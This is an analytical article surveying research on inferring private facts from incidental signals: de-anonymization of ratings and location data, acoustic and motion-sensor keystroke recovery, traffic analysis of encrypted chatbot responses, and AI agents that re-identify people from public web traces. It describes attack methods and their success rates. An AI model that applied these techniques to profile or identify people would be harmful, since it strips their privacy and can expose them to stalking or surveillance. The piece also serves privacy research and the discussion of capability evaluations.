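# Inferring private information from incidental signals, and whether frontier AI evaluations should measure it

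## What does it mean to infer a secret from an incidental signal?

Inference from incidental signals means working out private facts about people from data they or their devices give off while doing something else. Researchers in computer security and statistics have studied it for decades, usually one kind of signal at a time. Language models and other general-purpose AI systems are the newest tools for it.

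Suppose a woman chatting with a colleague mentions a few films she has watched lately and what she thought of them. Her film-rental company has published its customers' ratings without their names. Narayanan and Shmatikov (2008), in *Robust De-anonymization of Large Datasets*, pointed out that a chat like this may be enough for the colleague to find her row in the published data. That row would also show every other film she rated, including those she would not have mentioned at work.

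The film titles in that chat are an incidental signal, meaning data that someone gives off as a by-product of doing something else. The sound of typing and the background of a photograph are other examples. A side channel is a route by which a device or system leaks information through its physical or observable behaviour rather than its intended output. Official definitions of the term are often narrower. NIST's *Side-Channel Attack*, in the US standards agency's glossary, covers only leaks from cryptographic systems, through timing, power consumption, and electromagnetic or acoustic emissions. MITRE's *Side-Channel Attack*, from a catalogue of threats to spacecraft, is broader. It refers to "physical byproducts of computation rather than the intended interfaces", which also fits keyboards and phones.

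Attribute inference means working out a fact about a person that the data does not state, such as their age, income or home city. Deanonymization means linking unnamed data to a real identity or to another account of the same person. The two often go together. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson et al., 2026) describes deanonymization as profiling an anonymous person from their posts and then matching the profile to a known identity, so attribute inference is the first step. In the water cooler example, the order is reversed. The listener already knows the name, looks for the record, and then learns the private facts.

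### Inference and memorization

Inferring a secret is different from repeating training data. Language models sometimes store rare passages and reproduce them, including personal details, and researchers have studied this problem far more than inference. In *Position*, Mireshghallah and Li (2025) sorted 1,322 papers on AI privacy from leading conferences and found that 48.4% were about leakage of training data, while 5.8% were about what they call indirect attribute inference. In their scheme, a model acts as a data store when it regurgitates text, an inference engine when it deduces someone's location from a photograph, and a search engine when it gathers scattered public facts.

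*On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) calls the line between memorization and inference a "fundamental distinction". It matters in practice because, as *Beyond Memorization* (Staab, Vero and colleagues, 2023) points out, memorization can expose only what was in the training data, while inference works on any text that someone gives the model. A model could therefore infer private information from a message written this morning, even though the message was not in its training data.

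The term "attribute inference" has two meanings. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) uses it for targeting properties that nobody has explicitly disclosed, which is the sense above. In an older usage, an "attribute inference attack" recovers missing details of the records that a model trained on, and Mireshghallah and Li classify the term under training-data leakage.

Some cases fall near the border between inference and memory. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews from a 2020 machine-learning conference. The model named the right reviewer for 55% of them. It cannot have memorized the answers, because neither the reviews nor their authorship had ever been public. But its accuracy depended on how much of a reviewer's other writing was probably in the model's training data, so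 the inference drew on a kind of memory of the author. The case still counts as inference because the link between text and name was new.

### How harmless facts add up

The films in the water-cooler chat are not secrets, and each of them has thousands of viewers. They become identifying in combination, and there is a simple way to measure how fast. EFF, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a US digital-rights group, sets out the sum. If a fraction *p* of people share a trait, learning that someone has it supplies

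information = −log₂ *p* bits.

One bit of information halves the number of people a signal could refer to. Narrowing about 8 billion people down to one takes log₂(8,000,000,000) ≈ 33 halvings, or 33 bits. Learning that someone has a trait found in one person in 1,000 provides log₂(1,000) ≈ 10 bits.

If four such traits are independent, meaning that having one makes a person neither more nor less likely to have the others, together they supply about 40 bits, more than the 33 needed to single out one person on Earth. Out of 8 billion people, one trait leaves 8 million, two leave 8,000 and three leave 8. Four leave 0.008 on average, so if a real person fits all four, the chance that anyone else on Earth does too is below 1%.

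Doubles are rare with 7 bits to spare, but with only one spare bit, the expected number of other people who fit is one half, so many people will have a double.

Correlated traits supply less information than this, because the earlier traits already reveal part of what the later ones would. In EFF's example, a star sign is worth 3.58 bits and a birthday 8.51, but someone who knows the birthday learns nothing from the star sign. Someone who knows only that the birth month is December would learn 1.63 bits from "Capricorn." Each new fact's value therefore depends on its frequency among the people who fit the facts so far. Suppose each of the last three traits above still occurs in one person in 1,000 overall, but in one in ten of those who fit the earlier traits. Each then adds 3.3 bits, the total drops from 40 to 20, and about 8,000 people remain.

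For a particular person, dependence between signals can also increase the total information they reveal. Sweeney's *Simple Demographics Often Identify People Uniquely* (2000) describes a Chicago postcode that consisted mainly of a retirement community and had fewer than 12 residents under 65. Knowing that someone is under 65 does little to identify them among all Americans, but within that postcode it leaves fewer than 12 candidates. Averaged over a whole population, though, dependence only ever reduces the total.

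### Postcodes, birthdays and film ratings

The best-known number in the field comes from Sweeney's paper, which found that postcode, sex and full date of birth together were likely to single out 87% of the US population, or 216 million of the 248 million people in the 1990 census. The share fell to 53% when the postcode was replaced with the town, and to 18% when it was replaced with the county.

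The 87% is an estimate, and probably too high. Sweeney worked from census summaries. For each postcode and age band she compared the number of residents with the number of possible combinations of birth date and sex, and where there were no more residents than combinations she counted all of them as likely unique. Between 19 and 24 there are 4,380 combinations, so a postcode with 4,000 people of that age yields 4,000 unique people. If birthdays fall at random, only about 40% of those people would really have a combination to themselves. (In crowded postcodes the rule errs in the other direction and counts nobody.)

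Golle (2006), in *Revisiting the Uniqueness of Simple Demographics in the US Population*, redid the calculation with a formula for random birthdays and got 61% for 1990 and 63% for 2000. Golle lacked the details of Sweeney's method and could not explain why Sweeney got 87%, but suspected the census tables. The counting rule seems to explain at least part of the difference. About 60% is the safer figure, although papers still quote 87%. Golle also found that the unique share falls to 0.2% when only the year of birth is known instead of the full date.

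Adding up the bits of information gives a similar picture. Cook, in *Bits of information in age, birthday, and birthdate*, puts postcode, sex and birth date at 29.7 bits, slightly more than the 28 to 29 needed to identify one American. The margin varies with where a person lives. By EFF's count, living in a Beverly Hills postcode with 21,733 residents supplies 18.2 bits, while a Louisville postcode with 452 residents supplies 23.8.

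To name a person whose facts are unique, someone needs a second list that links those facts to a name. Sweeney showed how ordinary such lists are by buying the voter register of Cambridge, Massachusetts, for twenty dollars. *Reidentifying Anonymous Data* (Schneier, 2013) reports a later test in which Sweeney's team could name only 241, or 42%, of the roughly 579 volunteers in a public genetics project who had given all three facts. The genetics project confirmed 97% of those names, allowing for nicknames. AboutMyInfo's *How unique am I?*, a page from Sweeney's project, gives 84 to 97%, presumably because a stricter match rejects the nicknames.

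Narayanan and Shmatikov showed that people's tastes and habits, recorded in thousands of small details, identify them at least as well as the few standard facts in a census. Later work extended this finding to location traces. In October 2006, the rental company Netflix released about 100 million film ratings by 480,189 subscribers, without names, for a contest to improve its recommendations. It told customers that even if they knew all their own ratings and the dates, they probably could not reliably find themselves in the data.

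Narayanan and Shmatikov tested that by taking records from the dataset, giving their algorithm a few approximate details from each, and checking whether the details matched only one record. Eight ratings were enough to identify 99% of records, even with two wrong and the dates off by up to two weeks. Two ratings with dates correct to within three days were enough for 68%. Singling out one of 480,189 records takes about 19 bits, and for the remaining 32% those two ratings supplied all but about 3 of them. Obscure films helped more than popular ones, as the formula predicts, but the bits for separate films do not simply add up, because their audiences overlap.

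Their evidence for linking records to public profiles is much weaker. Narayanan and Shmatikov compared the Netflix data with the public reviews of a few dozen Internet Movie Database users, keeping the sample small to respect the site's terms. They found two matches, in which the best candidate scored 28 and 15 standard deviations above the runner-up. For nearly all the other users, the margin was at most 2. The two matches are very strong, but nobody confirmed them independently, and Narayanan and Shmatikov described the exercise as a proof of concept that did not show what share of reviewers could be identified. The study is therefore firm evidence that a few ratings single out a record, but it does not measure how often a public profile would supply those ratings. They also guessed at one matched user's political and religious views from the viewing history, which is again attribute inference,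 but about a particular person.

### Precision, recall and the candidate pool

A method for identifying people can fail by naming the wrong person or by naming nobody, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish between these failures. Precision is the share of the method's answers that are correct. Recall is the share of all findable targets that it correctly identifies. Abstaining, or giving no answer, raises precision if the method abstains on cases it would have gotten wrong, but it usually lowers recall.

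Suppose a system has to match 100 anonymous accounts to a list of 10,000 named people, and the owner of every account is on the list. With invented numbers, three policies might come out like this:

| Policy | Answers given | Abstentions | Correct answers | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always answer | 100 | 0 | 60 | 60% | 60% |
| Answer when fairly sure | 50 | 50 | 45 | 90% | 45% |
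| Answer when almost certain | 25 | 75 | 24 | 96% | 24% |

Which row is most worrying depends on how the method is used. A stalker with one target can check a doubtful answer by hand and may prefer the top row. Someone working through a million accounts would have no time to check, but at the bottom row's rates would still name 240,000 people correctly and only 10,000 wrongly. Sweeney's team reached up to 97% precision on the genetics volunteers, and about 40% recall if all 579 count as findable.

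The list of 10,000 names is the candidate pool, and its size strongly affects how hard the task is. Lermen and colleagues note that with two candidates, a coin toss is right half the time. Picking one person out of 10,000 takes 13 bits. Without any list, the task is open-world and can require close to the full 33 bits. A recall of 60% therefore means little unless we know the pool. Precision also falls when the right person is missing from the pool, because every answer about that person is wrong.

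### Practical obscurity

Most people whom such methods could in principle identify have never been in much danger, because nobody would go to the trouble. This protection is called practical obscurity, a term from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Department of Justice v. Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press* (1989). Journalists had asked the FBI for the parts of a private citizen's criminal record that were matters of public record. The Court ruled against them, holding that a person has a privacy interest in the compiled record even where the original information is public. In effect, it recognized that the effort of collecting the information had been protecting people.

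Lermen and colleagues apply the idea to pseudonymous accounts, which people assume are protected because deanonymization is possible in theory but too costly to carry out broadly. They conclude that this assumption no longer holds, mainly because models can pick up the same clues as a good investigator for far less money and time. They also concede that their test accounts were probably easier to identify than average, since many belonged to people who had openly linked their own profiles. How much protection pseudonymous accounts have lost is therefore still open to dispute.

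A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could enable severe harm. AI developers use the results when deciding on safeguards or release, often under a published safety framework. General-purpose models now do in minutes, for anyone who asks, some of the inference from incidental signals that used to take a skilled person hours, which raises the question of whether these evaluations should cover it.

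## What can the sound of typing and the pattern of encrypted traffic give away?

Each key on a keyboard makes a slightly different sound, partly because each sits in a different place. Asonov and Agrawal, whose 2004 study is most often cited as the first on keyboards, compared the plate under the keys to a drum, which sounds different depending on where someone hits it. Keys also differ in their distance from the microphone and in how fingers strike them. People can hear some of these differences. Okada, Ito and colleagues found the space bar easy to pick out by ear (*Transforming Keystroke Noise to Text*, 2026). Letter keys sound more alike, but their differences recur from press to press, so a specialised classifier (a model trained on labelled examples for a single inference task) can learn them from recordings labelled with the key that made each sound.

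In the 1950s, long before academics published on such leaks, British spies exploited the sound of cipher machines in the Egyptian embassy, according to the history in Harrison, Toreini and Mehrnezhad (2023), *A Practical Deep Learning-Based Acoustic Side Channel Attack on Keyboards*. Asonov and Agrawal's classifier worked on an ATM keypad and a telephone as well as on computer keyboards, but it needed labelled examples. In 2005, Zhuang, Zhou and Tygar recovered up to 96% of the characters from a ten-minute recording of someone typing English, without labelled examples. They grouped similar sounds and used the statistics of English to work out which letter each group stood for, much as people solve a substitution cipher.

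### One laptop and 900 key presses

Harrison and colleagues' classifier correctly identified 95% of keystrokes from a phone recording, and newer work usually starts from that figure. They pressed each of the 36 letter and digit keys on one MacBook Pro 25 times, with the phone 17 cm from the laptop. A second set of presses of the same size, recorded through the video-calling program Zoom, gave 93%.

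Each test used 180 of the presses, so 95% accuracy means nine mistakes. With so few presses, the true rate could plausibly be anywhere between about 91% and 97%, and the phone and Zoom results differ by only a few keystrokes. Five of the nine mistakes were on a key next to the right one, which fits the idea that position matters most.

The design probably made the task easier than real eavesdropping. Each key was pressed 25 times in a row in one recording, rather than as part of typed words. The test presses came from the same recordings as the training presses, so anything else that differed between recordings, such as background hum, could have helped the classifier tell the keys apart. In the Zoom test, the laptop recorded itself in a meeting with no other participants, so the sound never reached a listener on the other end. The software that cut the Zoom recording into keystrokes also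 needed the number of keystrokes as an input.

The Zoom result was fragile, too. In preliminary runs, dividing the key presses evenly by key instead of at random, with no other change, cut accuracy from 96% to 44%. Harrison and colleagues suspect that Zoom's noise reduction distorted the sound of some keys more than others.

The 95% figure holds for one keyboard in one setting. The study did not test the classifier on another laptop, with another typist or in another room. Harrison and colleagues argue that it might work on other MacBooks, because Apple sells few models and they share a keyboard design. *Et Tu, MacBook?* (2026) offers some indirect support, having found that key-specific vibrations recorded by the laptop's motion sensor carry over between MacBooks. Typing style also matters. In an earlier study that Harrison and colleagues cite, recognition fell from 64% to 40% when people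 touch-typed.

### Unfamiliar keyboards

Bai, Liu and Song had already measured part of this problem in 2021, using two laptops. Their system was 91% accurate in ordinary cross-validation and 72% accurate on typists and keyboards new to it.

The broadest test so far is a master's thesis, *Domain-Invariant and Language-Model-Assisted Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards* (Maurya, 2026), which collected recordings from 53 people on 37 laptop keyboards. The performance of strong modern classifiers fell by roughly 40 percentage points on keyboards that were not in their training data. Maurya's explanation is that they had mostly learned features of the particular keyboards they were trained on. A laptop's case, switches and position relative to the microphone affect every sound it makes, and a classifier trained on that laptop comes to rely on those effects. Maurya then trained a system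 to ignore differences between keyboards, which cut the loss to under 18 points.

Those points matter much more when the victim is typing a random password than when they are typing ordinary prose. If errors on different keys are independent, a classifier that gets a share *a* of keys right will get a random ten-character password entirely right with probability *a*¹⁰. That is about 60% when *a* is 95%, but 7% when *a* is 18 points lower and about one in 400 when it is 40 points lower. An eavesdropper who can try several guesses would do better than this, especially if the wrong keys tend to be neighbours of the right ones, but the drop is still steep.

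### Language models as correctors

If a classifier produces "Hwllo", anyone who knows English can fix it, because letters in a text are far from independent. A random letter carries log₂ 26 ≈ 4.7 bits, but Claude Shannon estimated in 1951 that a letter of English carries only about one bit for a reader who has seen the preceding text. The sound therefore has to supply only part of the information. Long before chatbots existed, researchers used simpler statistical models of language to correct such errors. In a 2010 study of printer noise, such a model raised accuracy from 72% to 95%.

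Large language models do the same job with more context. *Improving Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Keyboards Using Transformers and Large Language Models* (Park, 2025) used them to find and correct misclassified keystrokes in noisy recordings. Small models with extra training for the task did about as well as models 67 times their size. *Making Acoustic Side-Channel Attacks on Noisy Keyboards Viable* (2025) similarly reports that small models performed about as well as OpenAI's GPT-4o. An eavesdropper therefore wouldn't need a company's chatbot for this step, so the company's safeguards could not prevent it.

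Correcting the text at the end works less well, however, when the audio software has already chosen too many wrong letters, because the language model then has little to work with. Okada and colleagues instead kept alternative letters under consideration and used language models to help determine which sound stood for which letter. Like Zhuang, Zhou and Tygar, they needed no labelled recordings.

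Okada and colleagues tested this on four laptops and three English texts, with a phone nearby. The score is based on the number of single-character edits needed to turn the reconstruction into the true text, with 1 for a perfect match. From 150 keystrokes, their method averaged 0.941, or roughly nine wrong characters. Two older decoding methods, each followed by correction from a large language model, scored 0.397 and 0.311. All three methods worked from the same kind of sound data, so the older ones left much of the information unused. The newer method also often scored above 0.9 with 150 to 250 keystrokes recorded from three metres away, through a wall or in the background audio of online meetings.

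A method that learns each keyboard from the victim's own typing avoids the problem of unfamiliar keyboards, so the 40-point loss may offer little protection for English prose. The loss still matters for random passwords and card numbers, which have no linguistic structure to exploit and which Okada and colleagues did not try to recover. Passwords that people make up fall somewhere in between. Maurya found that a language model helped recover them because they follow common patterns.

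Recovering typed text from sound has some practical limits. Okada and colleagues checked the detected keystrokes by hand, and the meeting scenario works only if noise suppression is off or ineffective. In all these studies, specialised audio software had to turn the sound into candidate letters before a language model could help.

### Topics in encrypted chats

Encrypted internet traffic leaks information in a similar way. Encryption hides the content of each message but barely changes its length. Anyone on the route, such as an internet provider or the owner of a café's Wi-Fi, can see how large each packet is and when it passes. Chatbots usually send their answers as they generate them, one token (a word or part of a word) or a small group of tokens at a time, so the sequence of packet sizes follows the sequence of word lengths.

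In 2024, Weiss, Ayzenshteyn and Mirsky used a language model to guess sentences that fit the token lengths revealed by encrypted traffic. They reconstructed 27% of an assistant's responses and inferred the topic of 53%, according to the summary in *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026). Carlini and Nasr showed in *Remote Timing Attacks on Efficient Language Model Inference* (2024) that timing can also reveal the topic of a conversation, because some techniques for speeding up a model make it produce predictable text faster than surprising text.

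In *Whisper Leak*, the largest test on commercial services, two Microsoft researchers asked 28 models from major providers whether money laundering is legal, using 100 different phrasings (McDonald and Bar Or, 2025). They mixed these with 11,716 unrelated questions and trained classifiers to pick out the money-laundering questions from packet sizes and timing alone. They scored the classifiers by the area under the precision-recall curve, which is roughly the average precision over all levels of recall. Random guessing would score about 50%. The classifiers scored 98% or more on 13 of the 28 models. (The paper's text gives 17, but its table puts four of those between 97.1% and 97.8%.) They scored 82 to 84% on Google's models and 71 to 78% on Amazon's.

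Those scores come from a mix in which nearly half the conversations were about money laundering. McDonald and Bar Or also projected what would happen if only one conversation in about 10,000 were, and their best-known result is that for 17 models an eavesdropper could catch 5 to 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision. The projection is fragile. If *r* is recall and *f* is the share of unrelated conversations that the classifier wrongly flags, then

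precision = *r* / (*r* + 10,000 *f*).

The paper's figures fit a test with about 2,300 unrelated questions. If the classifier wrongly flags none of them, *f* is zero and precision is 100%. A single false alarm lowers precision at 10% recall to 2.3%, which appears several times in the table. A test of this size can't distinguish a false-alarm rate of zero from one in 5,000, at which precision at 20% recall would be 9%.

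Microsoft's *Whisper Leak* (2025), a blog post about the research, concludes that a government could "reliably identify" users who ask about monitored subjects. It also warns that the precision figures are projections, and this warning deserves more weight than the conclusion. The study shows convincingly that encrypted traffic can reveal a chat's topic, but not that anyone could search millions of chats for a rare topic without getting too many false alarms. Monitoring a few people already under suspicion is easier, because the topic is less rare among them and several chats from one person can be combined.

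Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) later tested broader categories in *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*. They recorded 60,000 chats with ten open models and trained classifiers to tell which of six kinds of request, such as coding or summarising, a user had made. On new prompts, classifiers using only the response's traffic picked the right category 67% of the time, against 17% for guessing. (The abstract gives 76.7%, which the detailed results do not support.) There were only 60 different prompts, all in categories the classifiers had been trained on.

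For the benchmark, Pouryousef and colleagues ran teams of AI agents, meaning models that act in several steps and often use tools, on ten kinds of task. A classifier could identify the kind of task 83% of the time, but its accuracy fell to 52% when the agents coordinated in a different pattern from the one in its training data, a problem similar to that of the unfamiliar keyboard.

### What the providers did

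McDonald and Bar Or began notifying providers in June 2025 and published that November. OpenAI and xAI acted in August, Mistral in September and Microsoft in October. Other providers declined to make changes, and several never replied despite repeated follow-ups. iTnews' *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no indication that anyone had used the attack in practice.

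OpenAI's fix, which Microsoft copied, adds a random amount of meaningless text to each piece of a response so that packet sizes no longer match word lengths. Mistral's fix works in much the same way. Cloudflare introduced such padding in 2024, after Weiss and colleagues' study. In McDonald and Bar Or's test on one Microsoft-hosted model, padding reduced the classifier's score from 97.5% to 92.9%.

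Microsoft considers the remaining risk no longer practical, although the improvement looks small. This is plausible for rare topics, because models that scored around 93% or less in the main test mostly had projected precision of about 2% or lower when the eavesdropper tried to catch a tenth of the target conversations. It is less reassuring for a suspect who is already being watched. On another model, sending tokens in groups of five or mixing in fake packets reduced the score by similar amounts, but the fake packets doubled or tripled the traffic.

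### Research agents on a user's own computer

Some people run AI agents on their own machines to keep their questions private. But these agents still visit websites, and the internet provider can often see the names of those sites even when the pages are encrypted. Jeong, Teymoorianfard and colleagues (2025), in *Network-Level Prompt and Trait Leakage in Local Research Agents*, found that research agents visit 70 to 140 sites per question in a quick burst. They gave a general-purpose language model the list of sites and a few examples, and asked it to guess the question.

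The headline claim is that the attack recovers over 73% of the "functional and domain knowledge" of users' prompts. That percentage reflects how closely the guesses matched the prompts, not the share of questions recovered. GPT-4 compared each guess with the original and rated the match from 0 to 1. Over 20 test questions, the average was 0.77 for the purpose of the question, 0.735 for the type of source it called for, and 0.52 for its specific subject. Even when the eavesdropper saw only 2% of the sites, the ratings for purpose and source type were 0.35 and 0.41, so part of the score probably reflects lenient grading or easy guesses. Most of the attack's success came from the names of the sites, and adding their timing brought no consistent gain.

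Jeong and colleagues also tried to infer personal traits from a simulated week of browsing. They used fictional people with 32 listed traits each, and had GPT-4o write 21 to 35 questions per person that reflected five of those traits. For most of these people, the model inferred 12 to 14 traits with a score above 0.7, and for at least one person it inferred 19. With three days of browsing instead of seven, it usually inferred 6 to 10.

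Health insurance scored 0.98 and veteran status 0.90, but most Americans are insured and few are veterans, so always giving the more common answer would also score well. The results for religion and race, at 0.73 to 0.77, are more worrying. Traits that GPT-4o had not been told to work into the questions generally scored lower, though often above 0.5. Real people may reveal more or less than these invented ones, and we can't tell which from this study.

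Chatbot providers can't fix this leak by padding their responses, because the agent contacts the websites directly. A VPN would hide the sites from the internet provider, but the VPN's operator could then see them. Jeong and colleagues had the agent research five decoy questions alongside the real one, which lowered the rating for purpose from 0.77 to 0.57 but added traffic. Having agents browse less may be more efficient. When the agent used only a tenth of the sites, the rating for purpose fell to 0.61, and a language model graded the agent's reports about as good as before.

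## What can motion and location data reveal?

An accelerometer measures changes in a device's speed along three axes, and a gyroscope measures how fast the device turns about each axis. Phones use both to rotate the screen and count steps, but the sensors respond to anything that moves the phone. A tap near the corner of the screen tilts the phone differently from a tap in the middle, each step jolts it, and its loudspeaker makes the case vibrate.

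Some of these traces are easy to see in a plot. In *Stealing PINs via Mobile Sensors*, Mehrnezhad, Toreini and colleagues (2016) plotted motion data from a locked phone lying on a desk, and the start and end of four incoming calls were clearly visible. Their plots also showed clear differences between sitting, walking and running. These were single demonstrations with one phone, but an ordinary web page collected the data and needed no permission to read the sensors.

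### Taps and keystrokes

Taps leave subtler traces, so Mehrnezhad and colleagues trained a classifier to recognise them. Ten students and staff sat in university offices and typed each of 50 four-digit PINs five times. The classifier identified the right PIN on its first guess 74% of the time and within three guesses 94% of the time, compared with 2% and 6% for random guessing.

This laboratory task was easier than guessing a stranger's PIN because the classifier chose among only 50 of the 10,000 possible PINs, and the same ten people supplied the training and test data. The training data therefore probably included other examples of the same person typing the same PIN. A second classifier identified single digits, so it could handle any PIN. Its first guess at a digit was right 71% of the time. If its errors are independent, it would get all four digits right about 25% of the time, compared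 with 0.01% by chance.

Letters are harder to infer than digits because there are more of them. Owusu and colleagues recovered 59 of 99 six-character passwords from a phone's accelerometer (cited in *Deep-Spying*, a 2015 study of smartwatches). A watch can also pick up typing on a keyboard through the movement of the wrist, but according to *Et Tu, MacBook?*, one watch study also needed a microphone to tell when the wearer pressed each key.

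The best result for recovering typed text comes from the motion sensor inside a laptop. *Et Tu, MacBook?* tested three people on three MacBook Airs. None of the people or laptops were in the training data. One person typed at a café table, one with the laptop on their lap and one on a mattress. The system got 94% of characters right overall and about 90% in random passwords. The paper's introduction gives 94% for passwords alone, but its detailed results do not support that figure. The system's top five guesses included the correct password for 39 of the 45 passwords.

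That is much better than most sound-based classifiers do on unfamiliar keyboards, although all ten laptops in the study were MacBook Airs. The method also requires a program already running on the victim's laptop. It relied on exact keystroke times from macOS because motion data alone could not reliably distinguish typing from trackpad use. Apple reproduced the leak and was working on a fix in May 2026.

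The same vibrations also revealed who was typing. Eight people typed the same passage on one laptop, and the software sorted their typing into eight groups without labels. It then assigned all 24 later stretches of typing to the right person. But everyone used the same desk, and a change of surface changes the vibrations, so this result may not apply to people who move their laptops.

### Speech

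Speech reaches motion sensors mainly through loudspeakers. In an early experiment described in *Et Tu, MacBook?*, a phone's gyroscope responded to a separate loudspeaker strongly enough for a classifier to tell a fixed set of voices apart. Later researchers used the phone's own loudspeaker, which shakes the same case that holds the accelerometer. *AccEar* (2022) reconstructed audio from those vibrations. *EarSpy* (2022) found traces of sound from the much quieter earpiece on a newer phone. The earpiece plays the other person's voice during a call, so that person could be overheard even if their own phone were secure.

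These were laboratory experiments, and they don't show that an accelerometer could record an ordinary conversation across a room. The methods need a sound source that shakes the sensor strongly enough, and iOS and Android now restrict the fast sampling that captures the finest detail. Coarser information may be easier to get. *Kinetic Song Comprehension* (2019), a study of phone vibrations and listening habits, cites work that used motion sensors to track metro journeys and identify what a nearby 3D printer was making.

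### The eyes of an avatar

Apple's Vision Pro headset lets people type by looking at a key on a virtual keyboard and confirming with a finger gesture. On video calls, it shows an animated likeness of the wearer, called a Persona, which copies their eye movements. In *GAZEploit*, Wang, Zhan and colleagues (2024) recorded Personas in Zoom meetings and inferred what the wearers were typing. They tested this on 30 participants, who chose some of the text themselves.

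The paper's headline accuracy of over 80% is based on up to five guesses per key. On the first guess, the system got 38.7% of characters right in messages, 34.6% in passwords and 59.1% in numeric passcodes. Random guessing would get about 4% of letters and 10% of digits right. In a separate test on whole sentences, the system identified 858 of 1,575 words after an average of 4.3 attempts each.

Wang and colleagues calculate that keeping five candidates for each character cuts the search for an eight-character password from about 220 trillion possibilities to 390,000. But the search succeeds only if the five candidates for every position include the correct character. They did for 77% of characters, so if errors are independent, the search would find about 12% of eight-character passwords and 4% of twelve-character ones.

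The system guessed 8.3% of six-digit passcodes on the first attempt and 25% within 32 attempts. A random guess would be right one time in a million, so the leak was real. But the participants used only 24 different passcodes, so these percentages are based on only a few successes. Apple fixed the problem by suspending the Persona while the virtual keyboard is active, according to *CVE-2024-40865* (2024), a notice from INCIBE, Spain's cybersecurity institute.

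### Head and hand movements

Virtual-reality headsets also track their wearers' heads and hands, and multiplayer games send this data to other players so that everyone's avatar moves correctly. In *Unique Identification of 50,000+ Virtual Reality Users*, Nair, Guo and colleagues (2023) tested how well such data identifies people. They used recordings from 55,541 players of *Beat Saber*, a game in which players slice approaching blocks in time to music. The players had installed an add-on that publishes recordings of their games. The researchers trained a classifier on about five minutes of play per person, then tested whether it could match recordings from other sessions, almost always on different days, to the right player.

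| Length of recording | Right player identified |
|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 48.45% |
| 10 seconds | 73.20% |
| 1 minute | 92.78% |
| 100 seconds | 94.33% |

Random guessing would correctly identify one of 55,541 players about 0.002% of the time. Identifying a player takes nearly 16 bits of information, and by the paper's estimate, about 12 of those came from measurements that mostly reflect height and arm length. Twelve bits can distinguish about 4,000 people, so body size might be enough in a small laboratory study. In an earlier study of 511 people who mostly watched videos, a classifier identified 95% of them from five minutes of data. Among more than 50,000 players, the way people moved mattered more. Accuracy exceeded 99.5% for players with at least 100 recordings and was much lower for those with five or fewer, perhaps because practice makes movements more consistent.

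The main limitation is that everyone played the same game. Slicing blocks is repetitive, which makes players unusually easy to compare, and people chatting in a virtual meeting may be harder to tell apart. Nair and colleagues compare motion with fingerprints as a means of identification, which goes further than their evidence supports. They tested the classifier only on players it had been trained on, so the study doesn't show how often it would mistake a stranger for one of them. The study also linked recordings to game accounts, which may not include a real name.

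### Four places and times

Over weeks or months, the places people visit identify them too. *Unique in the Crowd* (de Montjoye et al., 2013) analysed 15 months of location records from 1.5 million mobile-phone users. Each record gave only the hour and the antenna the phone was using, yet four randomly chosen records were enough to single out 95% of people. Singling out one person in 1.5 million takes about 20.5 bits of information, so each of the four records needs to supply only slightly more than five bits on average.

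Blurring the data does surprisingly little to protect privacy. De Montjoye and colleagues found that uniqueness falls roughly as the one-tenth power of the resolution. By that rule, making the data ten times coarser would leave 10^(−0.1), or about 79%, of the original uniqueness.

Other field data gives similar results. *How Tough Is Location Anonymization?* (2025) examined the movements of 100,000 people in Japan and found that one point singled out about 13% of them, two points about 97% and three nearly everyone. In payment records, four points singled out 90% of users, according to the survey *Privacy in trajectory micro-data publishing* (2019). High earners were 1.7 times as likely to be unique as people on low incomes, possibly because they shopped in a wider variety of places.

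*The risk of re-identification remains high even in country-scale location datasets* (Farzanehfar, Houssiau and de Montjoye, 2021) found that uniqueness fell only slowly as samples grew, using three months of phone records from a million people. With three points, 98% of people were unique in a sample of 100,000 and 93% in a million. With four points, 98% were still unique in a million. The study was a response to critics who objected that people look unique only because the datasets are small, and that most would have doubles in a whole country's records. One critic, El Emam, estimated that four points would single out only about 1% of people in a dataset of some 20 million.

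Farzanehfar and colleagues also tested El Emam's method on their own data. Two points singled out 86% of people in a sample of 200,000. From that sample, the method predicted that two points would single out 30% of the full million, but the actual figure was about 70%. The method assumes that everyone who isn't unique matches exactly one other person, and they proved that this assumption always gives the lowest possible estimate.

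The researchers had to extrapolate to larger populations. Their model, which uses how often, when and in how many places people's phones record a location, predicts that four points would single out 93% of people in a dataset of 60 million. They also calculated a lower bound that doesn't depend on the model, by extending the decline in uniqueness measured near one million people in a straight line. If people move independently, uniqueness falls more and more slowly as a dataset grows, so the straight line must give too low a figure. The lower bound is 22% with four points and 87% with five.

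The figure for four points is still very uncertain, with estimates of 22% and 93%, but El Emam's 1% looks untenable for phone records. Farzanehfar and colleagues varied their model's inputs widely, and the lowest of their 63 estimates for 20 million people was 43%.

### From a trace to a name

All these figures measure how often a few known points match only one trace. Identifying the person behind that trace requires a second source, as with the Netflix ratings. In 2007, John Krumm extracted the likely home addresses of 172 drivers from two weeks of GPS data and looked them up in a free online directory, but this named only about 5% of the drivers. Thees, Müller and Templ (2026), in *Agentic AI-Powered Re-Identification*, attribute the low figure to poor address matching and gaps in the directory.

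Thees and colleagues gave the task to AI agents running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. Like the agents Lermen and colleagues used with text, these could search the public web. The researchers recruited 43 people in Switzerland, who consented to the use of their real home and work addresses, and simulated three weeks of phone location data around each person's two addresses. The study falls between laboratory and field research because it combined simulated movements with real people and their real online traces.

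The agents named someone in 19 cases and were right in 18, a precision of 95%. With so few answers, the true precision could plausibly be between about 75% and 99%. Thees and colleagues searched the web themselves and judged 25 of the 43 people identifiable, so recall was 18 out of 25, or 72%. In two of the seven misses, the agents found the right name but withheld it as too weakly supported.

The paper compares its 72% with Krumm's 5%, but Krumm's figure covers all the drivers, including those nobody could have found. The comparable figure is 18 out of 43, or 42%. Going from 42% to 72% is still a large improvement, although part of it may come from the simulated data, which placed clear clusters of points around each home and workplace. Real traces can be messier, but they can also contain clues that the simulation left out, such as regular visits to a sports club.

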